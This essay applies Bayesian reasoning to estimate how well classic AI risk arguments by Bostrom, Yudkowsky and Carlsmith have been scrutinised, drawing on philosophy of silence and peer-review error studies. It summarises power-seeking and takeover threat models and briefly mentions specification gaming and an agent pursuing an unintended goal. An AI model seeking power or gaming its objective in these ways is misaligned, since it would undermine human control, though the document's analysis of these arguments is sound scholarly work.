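# Estimating how hard and how competently an AI risk argument has been scrutinized

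## Why it matters how hard critics have looked

An AI risk argument is a chain of premises and inferences which concludes that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the best-known ones between about 2008 and 2014, and donors, governments and AI companies have since acted on them. The arguments mostly concern machines more capable than any that existed at the time, so there are few ways to test them directly. Supporters therefore often defend them by saying that many clever people have known them for years and nobody has refuted them. This is a reason for confidence only if those people looked for a mistake and were competent enough to find one if it existed.

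Howie Lempel interviewed Ben Garfinkel, a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in a podcast episode for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours (*Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Lempel, Wiblin and Harris 2020). Lempel asked whether it was reasonable to be confident in the arguments of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) because it had been out for years and no persuasive counterargument had appeared. Garfinkel replied that few sceptical experts had engaged with the arguments in any detail, so the lack of a rebuttal was only weak evidence that they were right.

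Garfinkel had already made this complaint in a 2018 talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*. The little published writing on how an AI accident could derail civilisation consisted of *Superintelligence*, Yudkowsky's essays and a handful of shorter pieces, and there was even less substantive criticism of it. Many people had dismissed the arguments, but hardly any sceptical expert had written out, point by point, where they went wrong. Most of the writing also came before the rise of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems, and relied on loose concepts such as "optimization power" and toy examples such as a factory owner telling a superintelligent machine to maximise paperclips. Many AI researchers found the arguments implausible and looked no further. Garfinkel thought supporters should take that reaction seriously, though most of these researchers had read only a summary.

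According to the introduction to the interview, Garfinkel, whose first degree was in physics, mathematics and philosophy, had probably examined the classic arguments as carefully as almost anyone in the world. By then, philanthropists had already spent millions of dollars, and many people had changed careers, because of those arguments.

The complaint needs one correction, because some people had scrutinized the classic arguments. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, a follow-up discussion that Garfinkel hosted, Wei Dai, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, objected that people there had noticed important problems with those arguments. Garfinkel agreed, and said that Robin Hanson and Katja Grace had written good critiques more than a decade earlier. It is harder to say how valuable this scrutiny was.

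### The arguments in brief

Four arguments supply most of the examples in this debate.

*Instrumental convergence* is the idea that some goals are useful for achieving almost any other goal. The obvious example is staying alive, since a machine that no longer runs can neither fetch coffee nor make paperclips (Tarsney 2025, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*). Other examples are acquiring resources, gathering information and keeping options open, and most of these goals can be grouped together as forms of power. If the idea is right, we can predict that a capable agent will have some reason to want power even if we know nothing about its final aims.

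Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, as quoted in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), holds that an agent with nearly any level of intelligence could have nearly any final goal. The thesis counters the reassuring claim that a very intelligent machine would work out for itself what is right. It is still disputed. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from values as unrealistic, because what an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs to survive.

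Proponents of the *coherence argument* say that capable agents will come to act like expected-utility maximizers, which give every outcome a number, weight the numbers by probability and pick the option with the highest total. An agent that instead prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a small fee for each swap and end up with what it had at the start, minus the fees. Proponents expect training to weed out agents with such weaknesses. Elliott Thornley replies in *There are no coherence theorems* that the AI safety community discussed this argument for about fifteen years while appealing to theorems that do not exist. Not everyone accepts that verdict. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) finds the argument weaker than the alignment literature has often presumed, and *Absolutist AI* (2023) calls its general status unclear.

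The *power-seeking argument* is the most complete of the four. Joe Carlsmith set it out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates a later version in six premises. By 2070:

1. it will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act as agents;
2. there will be strong incentives to build them;
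3. it will be much harder to build aligned systems, whose goals match what people want of them, than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy;
4. some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people, with very serious effects;
5. their power-seeking will grow until it has completely disempowered the human race;
6. that disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

The third and fourth premises of the power-seeking argument rely heavily on instrumental convergence, so critics often target that idea.

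### Why experiments settle only part of this

Researchers have tested pieces of these arguments. In one experiment that Thorstad describes, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it also acquired the goal of collecting keys. When they moved it to an environment with many keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. The result shows that an agent can pursue an unintended goal outside its training conditions, but it may not show much about catastrophe. Thorstad argues that no known example comes close to the degree of failure the power-seeking argument needs, and that many involve very simple systems.

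Negative results are just as hard to interpret. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a review that found strong evidence of specification gaming, in which a system meets the literal terms of its objective but misses the purpose, and no clear case of full, intentional power-seeking. The suggested explanation is that the systems were not yet sophisticated enough. A sceptic could instead treat the absence as evidence against the theory. Both readings fit the observations because the disputed premise is about systems more capable than those reviewed, and new systems may quickly change the evidence.

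Some steps in an AI risk argument are not empirical, or are only partly so. Whether the loss of human control would be a catastrophe depends partly on values. Whether "power is useful for most goals" supports "most agents will pursue power" is a question about an inference, and the way to check an inference is to have competent people look for flaws in it. Critics test these steps as experiments test empirical claims, so a reader who wants to know how well the steps have been tested has to ask how competent the critics were and how hard they looked.

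### What would count as finding a mistake

A *fatal flaw* is a false premise or a bad step whose exposure would remove most of the support the argument gives its conclusion. A clumsy illustration or a wrong date is not a fatal flaw. Garfinkel does not think the orthogonality thesis or instrumental convergence is incorrect as usually stated. Garfinkel thinks the mistake was to treat them as nearly sufficient for a high level of risk, which is a bad step rather than a false premise. Many classic presentations also assumed that AI progress would become sudden, extreme and concentrated in one place. If that is unlikely, they contain a mistaken premise as well.

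Here, an argument is *sound* if it has no fatal flaws. Logicians use the word more strictly, for an argument with true premises and a form that guarantees the conclusion. AI risk arguments rarely guarantee their conclusions, so an argument that is sound in the looser sense gives its conclusion real support, but the conclusion may still be false.

An *accepted refutation* is an objection that informed readers, including some who favoured the argument, take to expose a fatal flaw. The definition includes former supporters because opponents readily accept objections to an argument they already reject. For example, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon alleged in 2021 that the standard argument depends on using "intelligence" in two different senses. Häggström, who had defended the argument in earlier work, examined the charge in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence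 distinction* (2021) and concluded that the argument survives it. One such reply does not prove Müller and Cannon wrong, but an objection that supporters answer in this way is not yet an accepted refutation.

An *engaged critic* is someone who has read the argument closely and tried to find a flaw in it. AI researchers who read a summary and went no further do not qualify, however eminent they are. We cannot directly observe how much effort engaged critics have made, so we have to rely on a *proxy*, an observable sign such as the number of critics or the years an argument has been in print. Proxies can mislead badly. For example, *Superintelligence* was famous, but by Garfinkel's account its fame was a poor guide to how many experts had worked through it.

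### Truth, soundness and scrutiny

People easily confuse whether a conclusion is true, whether a particular argument for it is sound, and how well anyone has examined that argument. In the interview with Lempel and colleagues, Garfinkel drew a comparison to a mathematical proof with gaps. Finding a gap does not show that the theorem is false, because someone may fill the gap or prove the theorem another way. Until then, the proof as written does not establish the theorem, and a reader who believed the theorem only because of that proof should be less confident in it.

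The comparison with mathematics makes AI risk arguments look easier to check than they are. Mathematicians mostly agree on what a gap is, and can often settle a disagreement by writing out the missing lines. Readers of an argument about "goals" and "power" may disagree over whether a step is missing at all.

Accepting or rejecting one argument or premise does not settle how likely an AI catastrophe is. Garfinkel no longer finds the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling, but puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at somewhere between 0.1% and 1%, and considers that more than enough to justify a lot of work on the problem. Tarsney defends one premise of the power-seeking story, that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but remains unsure how much weight the whole story deserves. If Thorstad is right that the leading defences of instrumental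 convergence fail, those defences do not support the catastrophe claim, but the claim could still be true for reasons that nobody has written down.

How well critics have examined an argument should affect how confident an onlooker is that the argument is sound. It doesn't prove soundness either way, because an argument that no one has read may be flawless, and hundreds of people may miss the flaw in a popular one. The change in confidence should carry over to the argument's conclusion, but to a smaller extent, because other arguments, or plain caution about a powerful new technology, may support the same conclusion.

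### The problem of versions

Critics examine particular sentences, so a record of scrutiny applies to one fixed written version of an argument. In the dispute over Ben Garfinkel's interview, two careful people, Garfinkel attacking the classic arguments and Søren Elverlin defending them, could not easily agree on which text was under discussion. Elverlin's *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel* answered the 158-minute interview with 80 minutes of video. Its main complaint was that several of the arguments Garfinkel criticized do not appear in *Superintelligence* or in the "AI-Foom debate", an exchange between Yudkowsky and Hanson about how suddenly AI would take off. Elverlin also thought an interview was poorly suited to close criticism, because a speaker cannot place every qualifier with care or give a reference for each claim. Lempel replied by pointing to four written documents in which Garfinkel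 had made some of the same points. Elverlin had seen them but put them aside early on, and now thought that this might have been a mistake.

Whether an objection succeeds may depend on a few words in the claim it targets. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* distinguishes two forms of the thesis. In the strong form, almost any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in any given environment, while in the weak form, each such pairing is possible in at least one environment. The paper's counterexamples depend on the environment, so they count against only the strong form.

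The same problem arises on a larger scale with instrumental convergence. Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power would help with a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue it, and that they are likely to pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad has other values and so would not rob a bank to get it. A critic could spend a year on the first claim and find nothing wrong with it, yet have tested almost nothing that the catastrophe argument needs. Tarsney finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but sees limits on how far it predicts behaviour. Counting Tarsney as a supporter of instrumental convergence and Thorstad as an opponent would treat different claims as one.

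Even sympathetic or neutral restatements can change an argument. Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on the ones before it, and Thorstad drops the conditions for simplicity. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps its claims onto Carlsmith's premises and notes that the two sets are closely related but not identical. Evidence for or against one set is therefore weaker evidence about the other.

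Revising an argument adds parts that critics have had less time to check. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* appeared several years after *Superintelligence*, and Carlsmith describes it as an attempt to respond to objections to earlier work and to avoid relying on models of utility maximization. Good arguments should develop this way, but the critics of 2014 cannot have checked the repaired passages. The parts that Carlsmith carried over unchanged keep whatever scrutiny they had received. In the 2018 talk, Garfinkel warned of a less healthy case, "justification drift", in which a community's concern stays constant while its reasons change, possibly because the concern never rested on those reasons. Repair and drift may look much alike from outside, and in both cases the years that critics spent on the old reasons are poor evidence for the new ones. If Thornley is right about coherence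 theorems, Carlsmith's version is largely unaffected, since it tries to do without utility maximization. For the same reason, it gains little support from the fifteen years in which the coherence argument stood without an accepted refutation.

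## Turning "nobody has refuted it" into a likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader picks one written version of an AI risk argument and knows of no accepted refutation of it. Either the argument is sound, or it has a fatal flaw that the reader has not heard about. To work out how much the absence of a known refutation should change their confidence in the argument, the reader has to compare how probable that absence would be in each case.

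### The formula

Bayes' rule is the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Let S be the claim that the argument is sound, F the claim that it has a fatal flaw, and N the observation that no accepted refutation has reached the person judging. Written with odds, and with the vertical bar meaning "given", the rule is:

P(S | N) / P(F | N) = [P(S) / P(F)] × [P(N | S) / P(N | F)]

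The first fraction on the right is the reader's odds that the argument is sound before considering the silence. The second is the *likelihood ratio* (LR), how many times more probable the silence is if the argument is sound than if it is flawed.

Two numbers fix the likelihood ratio. The *detection probability*, d, is the chance that a fatal flaw, if present, would by now have led to an accepted refutation known to the person judging. If the argument is flawed, the chance of silence is therefore 1 − d, the *miss probability*. The *false refutation rate*, f, is the chance that people would by now wrongly regard a sound argument as refuted, so if the argument is sound, the chance of silence is 1 − f. Hence:

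LR = (1 − f) / (1 − d)

The table shows some values, with the confidence in soundness that a reader who started at 50% should end up with.

| f | d | LR | Confidence after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 67% |
| 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 91% |
| 0 | 0.99 | 100 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 64% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 49% |

The odds rise fastest as d approaches 1. Raising d from 0 to 0.5 only doubles them, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies them by ten. Anyone who treats the lack of a refutation as close to proof is therefore assuming that critics would almost certainly have caught a flaw. The result also depends on the reader's starting probability. A reader who began at 20% and thinks d is 0.5 should move only to 33%.

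If f is greater than d, the likelihood ratio falls below 1 and the silence counts against the argument. This could happen in a community whose members share the mistaken assumption behind a flawed argument and dislike unfamiliar premises that happen to be true. They would attack sound arguments more readily than flawed ones, so an argument they left alone would be slightly more likely to be flawed.

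### Is this just the argument from ignorance?

Logic textbooks have long listed the *argument from ignorance*, in which someone infers a claim from the lack of evidence against it, as a fallacy. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) gives the example "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" and contrasts it with "this drug is safe, because no-one has found any side effects". The second argument seems reasonable if someone has run proper tests. Mike Oaksford and Ulrike Hahn proposed in 2004 that such arguments differ in their probabilities and not in their form.

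Their account treats the search for side effects as a diagnostic test. The test's *sensitivity*, n, is the chance that it shows a toxic effect if the drug is toxic. Its *selectivity*, l, is the chance that it shows none if the drug is safe. If h is the prior probability that the drug is toxic, the probability that it is safe after a clear test is:

l(1 − h) / [l(1 − h) + (1 − n)h]

The same calculation applies to AI risk arguments if "fatally flawed" replaces "toxic" and "accepted refutation" replaces "toxic effect". Sensitivity becomes d and selectivity becomes 1 − f. The posterior odds of soundness are then the prior odds multiplied by (1 − f) / (1 − d), as in the formula above.

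The account also explains why a refutation is usually more informative than silence. For someone who starts at even odds, this holds whenever selectivity exceeds sensitivity and the two add up to more than 1. With d at 0.5 and f at 0.1, an accepted refutation would make that person 83% confident that the argument was flawed, while silence would make them only 64% confident that it was sound.

Hahn and colleagues ran two experiments to see whether people judge such arguments in roughly this way. In the first, 73 students and staff at Cardiff University read short dialogues on four topics, such as whether privatising public transport is beneficial. In each dialogue, one speaker already held a view and the other offered a reason to hold it more firmly. The researchers varied whether the claim was positive or negative, whether the first speaker was "fairly convinced" or only "sort of believed"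 it, and how reliable the source was. For the transport dialogue, the source was either a non-governmental research body or passers-by in a television street interview. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the first speaker should now be.

All three factors made a statistically significant difference in the predicted direction, but source reliability had a much larger effect than the other two. Arguments from the more reliable source averaged 5.58, against 3.21 for the less reliable one. Positive arguments averaged 4.53 and negative ones 4.27, and the stronger prior belief raised the average from 4.32 to 4.47.

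The second experiment came closer to "nobody has refuted it", which, like the ghost argument, moves from a missing denial to a positive claim. Hahn and colleagues illustrate the form with a staff picnic. The organiser reports that Smith hasn't said he isn't coming. If nobody has replied to the invitation yet, this is no evidence that Smith is coming, but if everybody has replied, he is. The two cases differ in how complete the organiser's information is, which philosophers call *epistemic closure*. A railway timetable is nearly closed, since the train almost certainly doesn't stop at a station missing from the list.

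The researchers gave 72 undergraduates arguments about a library catalogue, a train timetable, hospital notes and newspaper reports of a secret treaty. In the four versions of each argument, the source affirmed the fact at issue, denied it, did not affirm it, or did not deny it. Each participant saw one version per topic. Arguments from a missing denial averaged 3.36, significantly above zero, and their strength varied with the topic. For the library catalogue they scored 6.16, compared with 4.0 for arguments from a missing affirmation.

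These results are good evidence that people do not reject every argument from silence, and that the reliability of the source matters a great deal to them. They are weaker evidence that people weigh silence correctly. A mean above zero is easy to get on a scale that starts at zero, and the researchers did not compare the ratings with the exact values Bayes' rule would give. Participants were also told how reliable the source was, whereas a reader of AI risk arguments has to work it out.

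Some philosophers instead explain the ghost fallacy as an illegitimate attempt to shift the burden of proof. Hahn and colleagues reply that this names the weakness without explaining it. Negative evidence is sometimes a good reason, so anyone who rejects it has to explain why it is a bad reason in that case. They think the ghost argument is weak because we doubt that our tests could detect ghosts and because we already thought ghosts unlikely. Similarly, a critic of "nobody has refuted it" as support for an AI risk argument should explain why d is low rather than just object about the burden of proof.

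### "I would have heard about it by now"

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has studied when silence is informative, including the inference that gives Goldberg (2011) its title, *If that were true I would have heard about it by now*. *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences* illustrates Goldberg's account with the example of an office worker in Manhattan who overhears a colleague say that Canada has declared war on the United States. The worker has seen nothing about it in the news and concludes that it is false. Goldberg lists five conditions that together make such a belief reliable enough to count as knowledge, special cases of luck aside. The right-hand column below adapts these conditions to the absence of a refutation.

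| Condition | The declaration of war | A missing refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Source existence | Some newspaper is disposed to report wars | Some competent people are disposed to criticise the argument |
| Reliable coverage | The newspaper reliably discovers and publishes such news | Critics reliably find fatal flaws and publish them |
| Sufficient interval | Enough time has passed for a report | Enough time has passed to read, think, write and reply |
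| Silence | The worker has come across no report | The reader has come across no accepted refutation |
| Receptivity | The worker would have seen a report | The reader would have come across the refutation |

The second condition is the easiest to get wrong. The same paper describes a hypothetical white industrial worker, Jim, in Detroit in the mid-1980s, who hears a colleague say that the police keep stopping Black drivers for no legitimate reason. Jim dismisses this because he thinks the *Detroit Free Press* would have reported it. In the story the claim is true, and racial injustice has kept the news from him. Jim could feel just as sure as the worker in Manhattan, but the newspaper he relied on did not reliably cover this subject. Similarly, someone who follows debates about AI every day would certainly hear of a famous refutation, but that doesn't help if the people best able to write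 one never read the argument.

Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, extends Goldberg's idea from news to objections. Levy asks when a layperson may dismiss an objection to an expert claim without having seen any expert answer it. The layperson must be justified in believing three things: that experts would have addressed the objection if it deserved a response, that it would have changed their opinion if it was good enough, and that the layperson would have heard about the change. The second condition is not on Goldberg's list. It is needed here because a published objection gives onlookers nothing to rely on until other experts accept it, whereas a newspaper report of a war more or less settles whether the war is happening.

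Levy thinks the third belief is often unjustified. Few people outside the field would hear of it if climate scientists revised their estimate of the warming caused by doubling carbon dioxide from 2.5–4 degrees to 2.45–3.98 degrees, or if the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini were given a new date. Laypeople can rely on coverage only for the broad outlines of matters that are central to public policy. The conclusion of an AI risk argument is of great public interest, but a fatal flaw may lie in a technical step, such as the one from "power is useful for most goals" to "most agents will pursue power". Newspapers might never report a change of expert opinion about that step.

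Levy concedes that the reliability of coverage is a fact about the world that people cannot always check for themselves. Someone who wrongly dismisses good objections to bad science may be in the same state of mind as someone who rightly dismisses bad objections to good science. A strong feeling that one would have heard of a refutation is therefore poor evidence that d is high.

### Four links

We can make d easier to judge by breaking it into steps. For a fatal flaw to become an accepted refutation that the reader knows of:

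1. competent critics must engage with the argument;
2. at least one of them must find the flaw;
3. someone must state it publicly;
4. informed readers must recognise it as fatal, and the news must reach the person judging.

The detection probability is the product of the four probabilities, provided that each is the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose they are 0.9, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7. These are illustrative numbers, and the 0.6 stands for all the engaged critics together, since any one of them may do much worse. Then:

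d = 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.26

If f is 0, the likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.74, or about 1.36, which raises a reader's credence from 50% to about 58%. The whole chain succeeds only about a quarter of the time, even though each step is more likely than not to succeed.

Historians face the same problem when they infer that an event never happened because no surviving text mentions it. Milstead, in *Religion and Arguments from Silence* (2018), describes Timothy McGrew's method of multiplying three probabilities: that an author would have noticed the event, that the author would have recorded it, and that the record would have survived and be known to historians today. If each is 0.9, silence raises the probability that the event never happened from 0.5 to 0.79. If each is 0.67, it stays below 0.6.

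Milstead then considers second-hand silence. The Victorian critic Walter Cassels argued that Papias, a second-century bishop, did not know the Gospel of John, because the later historian Eusebius does not report that Papias mentioned it. Milstead therefore needs three probabilities for Papias and three more for Eusebius. Six probabilities of 0.95 give about the same result as three of 0.9, but if all six are 0.6, the silence is almost no evidence. People often rely on second-hand silence about AI risk arguments too. Someone who has heard on a podcast that nobody has refuted an argument is relying both on the critics and on how carefully the speaker looked for their work.

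Since d is a product of probabilities, it can't be larger than the smallest of them. If the smallest is m, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 / (1 − m). If the chance that competent critics engage is only 0.1, the ratio is at most 1.11, even with perfect critics, complete openness and a perfectly informed reader. In the example with four links, raising the first probability from 0.9 to 1 increases the ratio only from 1.36 to 1.42, while raising the second from 0.6 to 1 increases it to 1.79. It therefore makes sense to look for the weakest link before refining the estimates of the others.

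Ben Garfinkel's complaint about the classic AI risk arguments concerns the first link. Wei Dai's correction points to the fourth, since people were still citing the lack of persuasive counterarguments long after Robin Hanson and Katja Grace had published theirs. Those critiques may not have exposed a fatal flaw, but if they did, the failure came after publication, and hiring more critics would not have fixed it.

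The third link depends heavily on who is silent. According to *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, people often stay silent because what they would like their audience to believe conflicts with constraints such as the need to be accurate. A well-known opponent of an AI risk argument who has studied it and published no refutation probably does not have a convincing one. However, a critic who doesn't particularly want the argument to fail may have noticed a flaw and moved on to other work.

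### When d itself is uncertain

Nobody knows the four probabilities exactly, so a reader will usually find several values of d plausible. The right procedure is to average the miss probability over those values and then take the ratio. Using only the most likely value of d can make the ratio badly wrong.

Suppose a reader is 80% confident that competent people searched an argument thoroughly, in which case d is 0.95. The remaining 20% is for the possibility that nobody competent really looked, in which case d is 0. Using the more likely value gives a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.05, or 20. The correct calculation, with f at 0, is:

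average miss probability = 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.24

LR = 1 / 0.24 ≈ 4.2

The reader should therefore multiply the odds by about 4, not by 20. Averaging the two likelihood ratios would give 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 1 = 16.2, which is nearly four times too high. Bayes' rule uses the probability of silence if the argument is flawed, averaged over whether anyone competent looked. That probability is 0.24, of which 0.20 comes from the case where nobody looked. If the argument is flawed and no refutation has appeared, the chance that nobody competent looked is therefore 83%, up from the reader's initial 20%.

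Even a small chance that nobody really searched for flaws limits how much the reader can infer from silence. In this example, the likelihood ratio would rise only to 5 even if a thorough search were certain to find any flaw. To get a ratio of 100, the reader would have to be at least 99% confident that a real search took place. For a famous argument, finding out whether anyone competent has worked through it may help more than estimating their competence more precisely.

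The four links need similar care because they tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is an even chance that a field takes an argument seriously. If it does, critics have a 0.9 chance of finding a flaw and a 0.9 chance of then publishing it. If it doesn't, both chances are 0.1. Each link averages 0.5 across the two cases, and multiplying those averages gives 0.25. The correct combined probability is the average of 0.81 and 0.01, which is 0.41, so multiplying the averages makes scrutiny look worse than it was in this example. Describing whole scenarios, calculating d in each, and averaging at the end avoids this error.

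### The no-alternatives argument

Physicists have a related problem with string theory, which aims to describe all the fundamental forces together. They cannot yet test it, but some of them trust it partly because a long search has turned up no good rival. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) prove that failing to find a rival can support a theory, under fairly weak assumptions.

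Their proof works through a quantity that nobody can observe, the number of possible rivals that would fit the existing data and meet the same theoretical requirements. They assume that:

- a larger number of rivals never makes it more likely that scientists find none, and never makes it more likely that the existing theory is adequate, meaning consistent with all past and future observations;
- once we know the number of rivals, the failure to find one tells us nothing further about the theory;
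- the difficulty of the problem, which also covers the scientists' cleverness and resources, is independent of the number of rivals, and greater difficulty never makes finding one more likely;
- we are unsure between at least two numbers of rivals, and the smaller number makes both failure and adequacy strictly more likely, at least at some level of difficulty.

Failure to find a rival then makes it more probable that few rivals exist, which in turn makes the theory more probable. This holds even for someone who thinks there may be infinitely many rivals, as long as they are not certain of it.

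The theorem gives the direction of the change but not its size. Dawid and colleagues point out that the failure to find a rival also makes it more probable that the problem is too hard for present-day science, and it may support that explanation more strongly than it supports the theory. Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, concedes more bluntly that perhaps scientists "just have not been diligent or clever enough". Someone who already finds this plausible and doubts that rivals are scarce will learn little about the theory from the failed search.

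The example of the uncertain search shows the same effect with its numbers reversed, so that the reader thinks it 80% likely that nobody competent looked. The average miss probability becomes 0.81 and the likelihood ratio about 1.2. For a reader who starts at even odds, silence raises the probability that the argument is sound from 50% to 55%, and the probability that nobody competent looked from 80% to 88%.

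Daniele Oriti, a physicist who works on quantum gravity, rejects the no-alternatives argument altogether. In *No alternative to proliferation* (2017), he argues that a field never literally has only one candidate theory. Less developed or less popular ideas always exist, and "no alternative" means that the community has judged them not good enough. The criteria behind that judgement may be sound or unsound. Repeating that there is no alternative doesn't improve them, but it reinforces the consensus and so makes work on rivals less likely. Oriti adds that professionalisation, rigid publication and funding systems, and the growth of very large projects all push researchers towards conservatism.

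### From missing rivals to missing refutations

Much of this applies to AI risk arguments if we replace rival theories with fatal flaws. In *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, Eva and Hartmann (2017) similarly replace undiscovered theories with undiscovered arguments. They show that, under closely parallel conditions, failing to find a good argument for a claim is evidence against it. They regard the argument from ignorance as the same inference applied to the claim's negation.

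The step from the hidden number to the conclusion is simpler for flaws than for rivals. A theory with several rivals may still be the right one, so Dawid and colleagues need an assumption about how the number of rivals affects the theory's chances. An argument is sound, by definition, if and only if it has no fatal flaws. The number of flaws still affects d. If critics have an independent 0.3 chance of exposing each flaw, they will expose at least one with probability 0.66 when an argument has three flaws, but only 0.3 when it has one. If critics have exposed no flaws, that is therefore better evidence that the argument doesn't have many than that it has none.

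Oriti's objection also applies here, because "nobody has refuted it" usually means that nobody has refuted it to the satisfaction of the people who say so. Critics may have published several objections that the argument's supporters consider weak. If the supporters judge well, their verdict is useful evidence. If they set a standard for refutation that no objection to a philosophical argument could meet, d is close to 0, and the silence would have occurred whether or not the argument was flawed. The likelihood ratio can still be useful, because discouragement and prejudice lower the probabilities of the first, third and fourth links and so already belong in the estimate of d. But Oriti's point about reinforcement suggests that repeating that an argument stands unrefuted may lead fewer critics to think it worth their time, which would make another year of silence weaker evidence.

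Eva and Hartmann also point out that if the lack of good arguments for a claim counts against it, the lack of good arguments against it counts in its favour. Someone who considers only one of the two is ignoring relevant evidence. This matters when a reader moves from the soundness of an AI risk argument to its conclusion. If critics have failed to refute both that argument and an argument that advanced AI will remain under human control, the two failures support opposite conclusions, and the reader has to estimate d for both arguments.

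The largest difference is that physics has a record of testing theories. Dawid does not think that a lack of alternatives provides significant support by itself, so he proposes combining it with the observation that similar theories in the same field have tended to succeed when tested. For example, physicists trusted the Higgs mechanism, which explains how elementary particles acquire mass, well before experimenters found the Higgs boson in 2012. A run of such successes is hard to explain if scientists are just poor at finding alternatives. Oriti doubts that the record is so favourable, and cites the philosopher Kyle Stanford's finding that scientists have repeatedly failed to conceive of theories that later turned out to fit the same evidence.

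AI risk arguments do not have even a disputed record of this kind. Dawid and colleagues remark that their argument could in principle support philosophical theories, but that nobody could measure how strongly, because such theories have no history of empirical testing. The same is true of a chain of premises about machines that did not exist when its author wrote it. We have no collection of similar arguments that went unrefuted for ten years and were then decisively tested, so we cannot count how many were sound. Evidence about d has to come from cases where someone already knows where the mistakes are, such as texts in which experimenters have planted errors for reviewers to find.

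## How well a single critic finds flaws

In a planted-error test, an experimenter inserts known mistakes into a text, sends it to reviewers who don't know where the mistakes are, and counts how many each reviewer finds. The count estimates the chance that one engaged critic notices a given flaw. The best-known tests on people come from medical journals. The planted errors concern clinical trials, so the figures need adjusting for AI risk arguments.

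### Planted errors in medical papers

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*, analysed a test of 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. The experimenters inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors into each of three papers and sent all three to every reviewer. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors (29%) in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Houghton (2022), in *Keep calm and carry on*, reports that reviewers found only about one of the five minor errors in each paper.

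Reviewers noticed biased randomisation, a faulty way of assigning patients to treatments, more often than any other error. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not. Reviewers were worse at spotting errors about the context of the study, so detection rates varied widely around the 29% average. People who review trials learn to check the randomisation, and critics may be much less likely to find a flaw that nobody has taught them to look for.

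The reviewers also differed from one another. If each had had the same independent 29% chance of catching each error, the number found would have had a standard deviation of about 1.4. Houghton reports 1.9 for the first paper. The extra spread probably reflects differences in both skill and effort, since some reviewers recommended rejection before they had identified all the errors. The averages may therefore understate what the reviewers could have found.

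The same trial tested whether training helps. One group attended a course, another worked through a self-taught package, and a third received no training. On the next paper, the two trained groups found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, and the untrained group found 2.13. The advantage was no longer apparent six months later. The trained reviewers also recommended rejection more often (92% and 84%, against 76%), so training may have made them harsher as well as more observant.

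An earlier experiment at the *BMJ* had similar results. Researchers inserted eight errors into a paper that the journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. Among the 221 who replied, the median reviewer found two errors, nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. In another study, researchers asked readers to look for discrepancies in a published trial report, and a given reader had a 95% chance of missing any given discrepancy.

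At these rates, one critic's failure to find a flaw is weak evidence that an argument has none. Suppose an engaged critic has read an AI risk argument and found nothing wrong. Suppose also that the critic would certainly have published any flaw they found, and that everyone would have recognised it as fatal. If the critic had a 0.29 chance of noticing a flaw and f is 0, the likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.71, or about 1.4, which raises a reader's confidence in the argument from 50% to 58%. If the chance was 0.05, the reader's confidence rises only to 51%.

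People find many more flaws when they know what to look for. In one study, 119 early-career scientists who had never reviewed a trial each checked one manuscript, using an online tool that took them through the items a trial report should contain. They caught 83.6% of the inadequately reported items, while the journals' ordinary peer review of the same manuscripts caught 19.0%. They also wrongly faulted 37.1% of the adequately reported items, compared with 20.1% for peer review.

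If the catch rate is d and the false-alarm rate is f, the likelihood ratio from silence about an item is:

Ordinary review: (1 − 0.201) / (1 − 0.190) ≈ 0.99

Novices with the tool: (1 − 0.371) / (1 − 0.836) ≈ 3.8

Silence from the ordinary reviewers was no evidence that an item was in order, whereas silence from the novices almost quadrupled the odds that it was. The comparison is a little unfair to the ordinary reviewers, because nobody had asked them to check every item, and they may have thought some omissions too trivial to mention. But most critics of an AI risk argument are in the same position as the ordinary reviewers. They write about whatever strikes them, and may not mention the fourth premise only because they were interested in the second.

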